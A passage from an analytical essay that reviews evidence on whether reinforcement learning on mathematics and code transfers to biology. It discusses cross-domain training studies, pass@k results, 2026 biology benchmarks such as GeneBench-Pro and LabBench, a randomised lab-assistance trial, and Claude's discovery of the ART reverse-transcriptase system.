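The benefits also depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't raise its scores on every test. A developer therefore can't tell from rising mathematics scores whether a model is also improving in biology.

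*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of medical questions, used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with the versions they were trained from. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

Hu, Zhu and their team also trained three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse on the group of tests that included medicine. The copy trained on code improved at code and also got worse on that group. The gap between mathematics and the other fields widened as training went on. The team repeated the mathematics training with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which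 gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points outside mathematics.

They conclude that skills transfer between fields with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and code, and not to fields that depend on knowledge and interpretation. That conclusion is less secure because the third copy, which was trained on knowledge-heavy questions, also got worse on the knowledge-heavy tests. Whatever stopped direct practice from helping could also have stopped mathematics from helping. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may contain too little medical knowledge for better reasoning to help. Some of the scores also look like grading failures. One of the 18 models started from a version that scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose only possible answers are yes, no and maybe.

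The results may differ partly because the studies started with different models. Huan and colleagues used a raw pretrained model, which still had much to learn about working through any kind of question. The small model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through instruction training. Perhaps early RLVR training teaches habits that help almost everywhere, while later training teaches more that is specific to mathematics. Three or four experiments are too few to establish this, but if it is right, further mathematics training would improve today's leading systems less in biology than it improved these raw models.

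*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with a version that had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, mostly in mathematics and code. Both were then given the same medical training, and the version with extra reasoning practice did worse. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 35.7% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, while the original model scored 62.6%. After reinforcement learning on medical questions, it scored 32.6% and the original model scored 71.6%.

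This seems to count against the transfer route, but the reasoning practice consisted of copying solutions, which also damaged other skills in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. A model that had practised mathematics through RLVR might have kept more of its medical knowledge. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* scored each step of a model's reasoning for factual accuracy and for how much closer it brought the model to the answer. On four of five medical tests, the share of correct answers correlated more strongly with factual accuracy than with progress towards the answer. Mathematics training could therefore improve a model's reasoning but barely raise its test results if it lacks the necessary facts, although a model that can look things up might need to know fewer of them.

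### Which fields need their own practice?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on each of six kinds of task improved performance on the other five. They built a dataset called Guru with 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time.

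Qwen improved at mathematics, code and science when it was trained on other fields. It barely improved at logic, simulation and table tasks unless it was trained on data from those fields. The team attributes this to Qwen's pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training helped it use that knowledge. Training on other fields also improved results on easy mathematics and code tests much more than on the hardest ones.

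Biology could belong with either the familiar or the unfamiliar fields. Models have read millions of biology papers and textbooks, so factual questions in biology resemble the familiar fields. But scientists publish much less about how they chose between two experiments or why they abandoned a hypothesis, so a model may have seen little of that reasoning. By this account, training on mathematics would help with biology exams sooner than with biological research.

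When the Guru team kept only the harder mathematics problems, the 7B model's score rose from 15.8% to 21.7% on AIME, a mathematics test, but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on HumanEval, a coding test. Training on a combined set of 3,000 problems from each of the six fields matched or beat single-field training on most tests, although it used six times as many problems in total. These results fit Amodei's argument for training on many kinds of task better than the idea that any hard target is enough.

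There is weak evidence that training on mathematics can prepare a model for science questions better than a small amount of practice on science itself. At 32 billion parameters, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 55.7% on GPQA, while the Guru team's model, which had trained on all six fields, scored 50.6%. However, the order was reversed at 7 billion parameters, and the two models' developers had used different training procedures.

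### Training on biology and medicine

*PertMind* was one of two experiments from 2026 that trained models on biological or medical data. It applied reinforcement learning to gene-perturbation data, the kind used in the disputed benchmarks for predicting cell responses. The model got better at predicting responses in cell types it hadn't trained on. It also improved at related tasks, including inferring the cause of a response, predicting the effect of several changes at once and interpreting what genes do. It largely kept its general abilities.

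*MedCalc-R1* (2026) trained models on medical calculations and rewarded them for using the correct formula. Their scores also rose on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and rose more on GPQA.

These results support transfer from one narrow, checkable task to related tasks and, in the second experiment, from medicine to general reasoning. Neither experiment tests whether training on mathematics or code helps with biology. *PertMind* is better evidence for a mixed approach, in which developers find the few parts of biology that a computer can score and hope that skills transfer to the rest. This approach still requires some evaluation in biology, but much less than solving evaluation first would.

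### Does RLVR add skills or bring them out?

Researchers study this question by letting a model try each problem many times and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR only makes a model more consistent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls.

Suppose a test has two problems and the original model solves each of them 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%. With 64 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@64 is about 99.9%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but pass@64 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

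*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, across several families of models, trained models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. It concludes that the trained models' reasoning was already within the original models' range, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new patterns of reasoning. However, copying solutions also did the most damage to other skills in the experiments on mathematics.

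Later work found exceptions. Cheng, Hao and their team reproduced the crossover on the AIME with the 7B Guru model, at 64 attempts, but the 32B model stayed ahead of its original version at every number of attempts they tried. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house, both models solved puzzles that their original versions hadn't. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that pass@1024 fell in most cases but rose from 34.0% to 51.0% on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first. Pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

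They also found that Qwen used fewer different strategies after training on mathematics. Over 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the average number per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies aren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of sets of 16 attempts.

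Outsiders don't know what was in an ordinary model's pretraining data, so they can't easily tell whether a skill is new or was already present but rare. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. They controlled how many operations each problem required, using 2 to 10 in pretraining, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

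Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged. When the models were trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, they also improved on problems with 15 to 20, where their success rate had started near zero. The new ability came from combining familiar steps into longer chains. Training on problems that were much too easy or too hard didn't have this effect.

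Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could use their skills in a different setting, such as stories about schools after long practice with stories about zoos. Half the reinforcement learning problems came from the new setting, but reinforcement learning failed there when none or only 0.1% of the pretraining examples did. When 1% of the pretraining examples came from the new setting, all of them simple two-step problems, the models learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

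So a little early familiarity was enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but without it even direct practice failed. Large language models have certainly seen plenty of biology, but it is unclear whether they have seen the elementary steps of biological research, such as deciding that a strange result is an artefact. Stories about schools and zoos also share exactly the same underlying arithmetic, whereas nobody knows how much of biological research shares its structure with mathematics.

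*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally et al., 2026) found a similar kind of recombination in a normal language model. The team took a 7B model that already had pretraining and general instruction training, and trained it further only on logic puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16.0% to 36.0%. The model learned basic reasoning moves by copying puzzle solutions, and reinforcement learning linked these moves into longer chains of calculating and checking. Part of the gain came from steps the team added to the training because ordinary reinforcement learning had suppressed some useful moves.

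Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mathematical model that explains how the same training can help with one task and harm another. They treat an answer as two choices: the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics favours certain strategies, and the preference spreads to any question that looks similar to the model. In the limit of long training, and if the model carries out every valid strategy perfectly, its chance of success on a new question is

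(original probability of the strategies that are both favoured and valid) ÷ (original probability of all favoured strategies).

Suppose a model facing a question about a disease recalls a similar known case 60% of the time, reasons from quantities 30% of the time, and eliminates rival explanations 10% of the time. Training on mathematics favours the last two strategies, and at the limit the model uses them 75% and 25% of the time and never recalls similar cases. Its chance of success rises from 10% to 25% if only elimination works on the question, but falls from 60% to zero if only recalling a similar case works. Real training stops well before this limit, and the derivation relies on strong simplifying assumptions. Still, the example shows why a developer who wanted to predict transfer to biology would need to know which strategies biology rewards, and that is hard to find out without some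 way to evaluate work in biology.

Even if RLVR only brings out skills a model already has, it could be very useful. When a computer can check answers, a user can generate a thousand and keep one that passes, but a laboratory can't test a thousand proposed causes for one disease. If training raised a model's rate of proposing the right cause from once in a thousand attempts to once in three, it would change how biologists work, though the model's pass@1024 might not improve.

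### From small models to frontier systems

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, wrote on X that the result came from advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and from giving the model more computing time to answer, rather than from a method specific to mathematics. OpenAI published the model's proofs, which three former medallists had graded. It didn't publish the training data, a description of the method or a comparison with results in other fields.

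The announcement is therefore weak evidence for transfer, because a general-purpose method can still be trained on large amounts of mathematics, and the test was also in mathematics. Wei added that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, and that progress on them had required going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. OpenAI may have made this progress by finding better ways to judge proofs, in which case the result would support solving evaluation first.

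The published experiments are open to inspection but much smaller in scale, with models of 100 million to 32 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues' main runs each used about 61,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's main run used more than five million. Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. The 32B Guru model extended its range on the AIME, while the 7B model didn't. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the fields they had trained on, without a matching gain elsewhere. Leading companies also train on many kinds of task at once, so outsiders can't isolate the contribution of mathematics. A company could measure it by leaving biology out of reinforcement learning and then testing the finished model on biology.

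Some apparent transfer may also come from contaminated tests. If a model saw a test's questions during pretraining, practice in another field may help it retrieve the memorised answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found signs of such memorisation while cleaning their data. On some problems, a weak Qwen model matched the answer key more often than a stronger one did, and in many of these cases the key was wrong. They suspect that the weak model had memorised the wrong answers. They also cite earlier findings that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, and that this effect is much weaker in other model families. Most experiments on transfer use Qwen. Gains from retrieving memorised answers would disappear in research, where there are no such answers to retrieve.

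The tests are also short. Yin and colleagues limited each training answer to 3,072 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words, and their experiment didn't cover long tasks in which a model acts over many steps. A wrong answer to one exam question doesn't affect the next, but a mistake in the first month of a research project affects which experiments the team runs in the second. If a model makes the right decision 95% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of making 50 decisions without an error, and at 99% the chance is about 61%. Human researchers make mistakes too, but their projects survive because someone notices that the results don't fit and goes back, an ability that exam questions hardly test.

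## How well do general AI models do on biology tasks?

In 2026, AI companies and biology start-ups published several benchmarks that are closer to research than exam questions are. Some test whether a model can work out a fact from raw data, and others test whether it can decide what a laboratory should do next. General models, which developers train for all kinds of work, answer many of the data questions correctly but do poorly at choosing experiments. Newer models usually beat older ones on both. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from training on mathematics and code, because developers also train models on biology.

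### Working out a fact from raw data

Anthropic's BioMysteryBench consists of 99 questions about real biological datasets. In one, the model gets RNA measurements from two groups of samples and must identify which gene researchers had switched off in one group. In another, it gets whole-genome sequences and must identify which samples come from a certain person's mother and father. The experts who wrote the questions took the answers from the experiment's setup or a separate laboratory test, so the answers don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The model can install software, download reference data and use any method, because only its final answer is graded.

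Anthropic gave each question to as many as five experts. Seventy-six of the questions were solved by at least one expert, and the other 23 by none. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of those 23, the highest share of any Claude model. Anthropic concludes that its current models perform about as well as human experts and that the newest can solve problems a panel of experts can't.

The second claim is weaker than it sounds. The 23 questions are by definition the ones that none of the experts answered correctly, so a model needed only one correct answer to beat them. A sixth expert might also have solved a few. A fairer comparison would give every expert and model the whole set and compare their average scores.

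The models' successes on the hard questions were also less dependable. Anthropic ran each question five times. Of the expert-solved questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four runs. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% in at least four runs and another 44% in only one or two. A scientist with a question that nobody can answer would have no answer key, and so would struggle to tell which of five different answers to believe.

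The drug companies Genentech and Roche built a similar test of 100 computational tasks. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6, reports that the model scored 81% on the test and 69% on its hardest questions.

A low score on a test of this kind can come from errors in the answer key. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) looked for such errors in BixBench. Phylo sells Biomni Lab, an AI agent for biologists, which answered 52.2% of the questions correctly. When the company examined the failures, it found ambiguous questions and some wrong reference answers. One reference analysis had used already adjusted data in a statistical method that needs raw counts.

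Phylo and several outside experts then made a corrected set of 50 questions. Biomni Lab scored 88.7% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool, rose from 39.5% to 65.3%. Phylo chose which questions to drop or rewrite after studying how agents had failed, so the corrected set may also be easier. Even so, problems with the original set probably caused a good part of the original failures.

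Phylo also made one of the few direct comparisons with people. On 15 data-analysis tasks, graders scored each step of the work as well as the conclusion. Senior scientists from large drug companies scored 68.5, and Phylo's Biomni Lab scored 65.0. Junior scientists scored 48.5, close to general agents built on GPT-5.2 (51.4) and Claude Opus 4.6 (47.8). Fifteen tasks are too few to separate scores that differ by only a few points, and Phylo has a commercial interest in the result.

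### Long analyses with a chain of decisions

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) is a benchmark by researchers at OpenAI with 129 problems, mostly in genetics. Li and Ho simulated the data to rule out rival defensible analyses. Because they wrote the programs that generate the data, they can work out what a correct analysis should find and check that plausible mistakes lead to clearly different numbers.

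One problem concerns an invented disease gene called DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy, and then with a probability of one in four. The model has to estimate the risk for a couple in which one partner, who has African ancestry, has tested negative, and the other comes from a list of potential partners. The calculation itself is short:

risk to the child = chance that the tested partner is a carrier anyway × carrier rate among potential partners × 1/4.

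Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the first two numbers. The screening test is worse at detecting one type of mutation in people with African ancestry, so a model that uses the test's average accuracy will get the first number wrong. Only some of the potential partners have test results, and those who do aren't typical of the list, so a model that averages over them will get the second number wrong. The model also has to rule out signals in the raw data that only look like the mutation. The correct answers are a 3.96% chance that the tested partner is a carrier and a 0.277% risk to the child, which together imply that about 28% of the potential partners are carriers.

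A program marks an answer correct if its final numbers fall within a set tolerance, with no partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and 31.5% in a more expensive mode. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company, passed 16.0%. There is no measured human score for comparison, but OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that reviewers thought a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours.

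Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but carried on with an analysis that ignored it. Stronger models were better mainly at acting on what they had noticed. The typical problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice ruins the answer. If these choices were independent and equally hard, a model with a pass rate of 28.7% would get each one right about 81% of the time, and GPT-5.2, which passed 4.9%, would do so about 60% of the time. So a fairly modest improvement in individual decisions can greatly increase the pass rate.

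Some of the failures may again be due to errors in the test. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. They found that one reference solution used the wrong version of a standard genetic method and another rejected a valid approach. Li and Ho fixed the faults they found, but nobody outside the company reviewed the other 47 problems.

### Answers that experts grade by rubric

Many biology tasks end in a recommendation, which a program can't check against a number. For *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark by Liu, Ho and colleagues, 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 750 such tasks, each with a rubric. Most of Liu's team work at OpenAI.

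In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity at many spots on a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four groups, name the main type of cell in each group, and recommend one or two targeted treatments for the patient. The rubric gives 10 points for recognising that two of the groups are tumour, 3 points for each of several possible drug targets, and 3 points for warning that a common type of immunotherapy may not work well because the tumour has no distinct group of immune cells. The pass mark is 70% of the 76 available points. An answer with the correct analysis and every target but no recommended treatment would earn 51 points, or 67%, and narrowly fail.

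Models can search the internet but get only one attempt and cannot ask questions. An automatic grader scores their answers against the rubric. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, performed best, earning 57.6% of the points on average and passing 36.1% of the tasks. The best general model, GPT-5.5, earned 51.9% of the points and passed 25.7% of the tasks. No model passed any attempt at 171 of the tasks.

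GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those that required it to use a file or web page. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. Li and Ho saw similar partial success in genetics.

A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that the tasks resembled real work. But Liu and colleagues give no average score for human scientists, so it is unclear whether a 36% pass rate is poor or respectable. Reviewers also accepted a task only if it had a verifiable answer or at least 90% of experts agreed on one. This makes the grades more reliable but excludes questions on which good scientists disagree, which are common in research.

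Published data are also tidier than what scientists see day to day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks from laboratories that work with biological samples. Agents have to interpret raw experimental data, and OpenAI wanted to include the failed experiments and ambiguous images that papers rarely show. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

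### Choosing the next experiment

After interpreting data, a biologist has to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on this decision. Gamow Labs, a start-up that produces biological data for AI, built it from 20 decisions in the private records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older benchmark.) The agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision and has to commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Because the records were private, the agent is unlikely to have seen the answer in training.

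Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with uncertainty of about seven or eight percentage points either way. Astra needed a median of 5 minutes for each task and Opus needed 35. The next best, Grok 4.7, met 29.6%. The agents did much worse when a criterion required them to choose something:

| What the criterion asks the agent to do | Criteria met, average of five agents | Criteria that no agent met |
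|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain an analysis | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Combine pieces of evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Read out or calculate a quantity | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. On the 70 criteria that Reilly and colleagues class as experiment design, Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 9%, and Astra scored 3%.

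In one task, four compounds kill cells, and one of them activates the NF-κB signalling pathway much more strongly than the other three within 15 minutes. The pathway might be helping to kill the cells, or it might switch on while something else kills them. The laboratory's records don't show which. The agent has to propose the next two experiments and put them in order.

One way to test whether NF-κB helps cause the cell deaths would be to block it and see whether the compound still kills the cells. If it does, the pathway is not part of the cause, and further work on it would waste weeks. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test the role of NF-κB, but they ranked it second, and the rubric required it to be ranked first. Astra met 4 of the task's 20 criteria.

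Reilly and colleagues then ran Astra again with one extra sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." This time it met 15 of the 20 criteria. They did the same for four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, each time pointing Astra to evidence it already had but not giving the answer. Astra made the right decision in all five.

In another of these tasks, the agent had to choose how to cut DNA into fragments for sequencing. All five agents picked the condition whose most common fragment was longer and ignored a large amount of DNA that the enzyme had failed to cut. With a hint to look at the whole range of fragment sizes, Astra made the same choice as the laboratory, but its total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

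The hinted runs show that the tasks were solvable and that Astra had the facts it needed. Reilly and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That is probably too generous, because the hints were more than reminders. In the NF-κB task, most agents had already thought of the right experiment, and the hint gave them a way to choose between their two candidates. Knowing which consideration matters is a large part of what a good biologist contributes, and only someone who already understood the problem could have written the hint. Astra could be very useful to such a person, but the test gives little reason to let it plan experiments alone. The test also can't show how reliably hints work, because it covered one model and five tasks, with one hinted run of each.

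The overall scores also need caution. Gamow Labs reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily, so the low scores partly reflect how it built the test. It offers to produce more such tasks for partners, which gives it a reason to show that models need them. Biologists checked every task, but the benchmark has no human score, and another expert who read the same records might also disagree with the laboratory. The rubric is based on what the laboratory's researchers decided, which might even have been a mistake. The gap between identifying and choosing is more informative than the totals, but a choice may be harder to match because the rubric credits only one of several reasonable options.

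A test could avoid relying on the laboratory's judgement by asking the model to predict what an experiment will find. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of this kind, Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. A model that predicted well could help researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing. But 21 results are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If each counted as one yes-or-no prediction, a model guessing at random would typically get 6 to 15 right.

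### How much of this is transfer?

OpenAI has tested several generations of its general models on biology, and the newer ones have mostly done better. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a chemistry benchmark included in the table below. Its 99 problems come from published drug research. In one, the model must use the results of earlier experiments to predict how strongly three related compounds will block a cancer-related protein, how easily they will enter cells, and how fast liver enzymes will break them down. GPT-6 Astra was better at explaining evidence than at selecting compounds, and choosing was also a weak point in LabBench.

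| Model | GeneBench-Pro, problems passed | LifeSciBench, tasks passed | MedChemBench, credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 20.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 25.7% | – |
| GPT-Rosalind (specialised) | – | 36.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | – | 58.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 83.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 82.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 84.5% |

These gains could come from skills transferring from measurable tasks, since general models got better at biology while developers were still arguing about how to evaluate it. The gains would look much the same, though, if developers had given each new model more practice in biology, and there are signs that they do. OpenAI built a specialised life-science model and employs people who turn biological research into scored tasks. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes turning messy scientific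 data into tasks for training and testing models, and says that the company is scaling this work up. Gamow Labs also offers tasks. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of each model's training came from biology, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

Comparing GPT-5.5 with the specialised model GPT-Rosalind gives a rough idea of what specialisation adds. GPT-Rosalind passed 10.4 percentage points more of the LifeSciBench tasks, about twice the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, general models would have needed about two more releases to catch up. Liu and colleagues found that specialisation helped most with explaining mechanisms (8.6 points), designing experiments (7.9) and critiquing or validating work (7.8). It made almost no difference when the model had to write out an exact DNA sequence or similar product. Specialisation therefore helped with the kind of judgement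 that people find hardest to score, at least as far as a rubric can capture it. Some of the gain may have another source, because GPT-Rosalind may have started from a stronger general model than GPT-5.5.

Comparing models from different companies gives some evidence against easy transfer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, passed only 4.6% of the GeneBench-Pro problems. OpenAI says that open models lag much further behind on this benchmark than their coding scores would predict, and concludes that open models are more specialised for code. In the same tests, Kimi K2.7 Code passed 2.3%, compared with 4.4% for the older Kimi K2.6. The difference is about three problems, so it could be chance, but the newer coding model showed no improvement.

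OpenAI's conclusion is weaker than it looks because a chain of decisions magnifies small differences between models. Under the same assumption of six independent choices, GLM-5.2 would have got each one right about 60% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 81%. That gap could look modest on a coding test with shorter problems. OpenAI also made the benchmark, and its own models came first on it. It used those models to find and remove easy problems, which should have put them at a disadvantage. But it also used them to find unclear instructions, which may have helped them.

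AI models have progressed much further in mathematics than in choosing experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The same model met 40.8% of the LabBench criteria overall and 3% of those on experiment design. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and nobody knows how a good biologist would score on LabBench. But the model never put the right experiment first, which it should have done at least once if its skill in mathematics carried over fully.

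### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that a common factor runs through benchmarks in different fields. A model that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so a single number for each model predicts much of the variation in its scores. In its simplest form, the idea is

score = average for that benchmark + (weight × the model's general ability) + whatever is specific to that model and benchmark.

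The common factor could be a general intelligence that practice in mathematics and code builds and that also helps with biology, but scores would be correlated even without one. If a company doubled its models' practice in both mathematics and biology with every release, scores in both fields would rise together, and a statistician would find a strong common factor, even if practice in one field had no effect on the other. Larger models and more pretraining data would also raise both scores together. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both grow with age.

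To show transfer, researchers have to change the training in one field and keep everything else the same. They did this in the experiments on small models, and the effects on performance in medicine were weak or negative. The common factor is still useful for forecasting. If developers keep making models in much the same way, rising math scores are a reasonable sign that biology scores will rise too, but they would be a poor guide to a model whose developers had left biology out of its training.

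### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show whether a model helps people get results in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested this directly. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of practical biology tasks, assigning them either to use language models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet without them.

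About 5% of the group with AI completed the core series, the main outcome, compared with about 7% of the group without it. This difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out chance there either.

To use a model's written advice in an experiment, a beginner has to ask the right question, recognise which part of a long answer matters, carry out the steps by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. The LabBench hints suggest this may be hard, because Astra needed a person to tell it what to focus on, and beginners are the least able to do that. So a model that answers questions about laboratory work well may not make its users good at doing that work.

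So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless. The trial also tested whether AI helps beginners, while automating biology would mean giving the planning to AI and the practical work to trained technicians or robots. Experienced biologists, who can spot bad advice and don't need help using a pipette, might have gained more or less than the beginners.

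The trial also cannot show what newer models would do. OpenAI says that GPT-5, its best model when it began building the first version of GeneBench, scored below 5% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol later passed almost 29% of the harder version. A gain of that size on computational tasks might make a large difference in the lab or hardly any, and researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

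## What have AI systems discovered in biology, and who checked it?

Unlike a benchmark question, a discovery has no known answer to check against, so people can judge an AI system's proposal only by examining it and testing it in a laboratory. In 2026 Anthropic published two projects in which its model Claude did most of the computational work and laboratories tested its findings and designs. In one, Claude searched DNA databases and found an unusual group of genes in viruses. In the other, it designed proteins to bind to particular targets. Anthropic built these Claude models for general use, so the results give some evidence of what a general model can contribute while there is still no good way to score most biological research.

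### How Claude found ART

Anthropic's biologists chose to look for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists already use in many laboratory methods. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that in bacteria the gene for such an enzyme often sits beside a gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA but does not use to make protein. A search for reverse transcriptases with unfamiliar neighbouring DNA was therefore promising before Claude began.

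Biologists normally search large databases with a program that collects relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen in advance. The program misses anything unusual that those features don't cover. An expert reading the results might notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could read the results and notice what the program misses.

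Anthropic put about 950 Claude agents to work on 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agents ran for about 21 hours, found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems for closer study and cut these to 20. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic says that the agents chose which leads to pursue, and that its researchers only wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments.

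*Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the instructions asked for unfamiliar partner genes and didn't mention repeated DNA. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just in front of an unusual group of reverse transcriptase genes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. In its log, it called the stretch "spectacular" because it could see an array of repeats that might resemble CRISPR. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the structure with known systems, searched the literature and wrote a report for people to review.

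Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the enzyme, a partner protein of unknown function and an array of 3 to 21 repeats.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the find to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Models get a lot of practice at noticing repeated strings when they learn to predict text, so this might be a small case of a skill transferring from ordinary text to biology. But Claude had probably also read a great deal about CRISPR, whose discovery began with odd repeats. Spotting repeated strings is also among the biology skills closest to what a language model already does.

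### What Anthropic has shown about ART

Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses. They store fragments of viral DNA between identical repeats, copy the whole stretch into RNA and cut the RNA into short pieces. Each piece guides a cutting protein to DNA that matches it. Scientists turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guide RNAs. If ART also used its RNAs as guides, scientists might be able to program it the same way.

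Several separate claims lie between "Claude saw some repeats" and "Claude found a gene editor", and the later ones are much harder to check.

| Claim about ART | How to check it | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| The viral DNA contains regular repeats | Count them in the sequence | A program can confirm it |
| Nobody had found the system before | Search the literature and ask specialists | Disputed |
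| The virus copies the array into short RNAs | Measure the RNA | Early experiments support it |
| The enzyme works | Test whether it copies RNA into DNA | Not shown |
| The enzyme uses these RNAs | Test whether they interact | Not shown |
| ART can edit genes | Use it to change DNA at a chosen place | Not shown |

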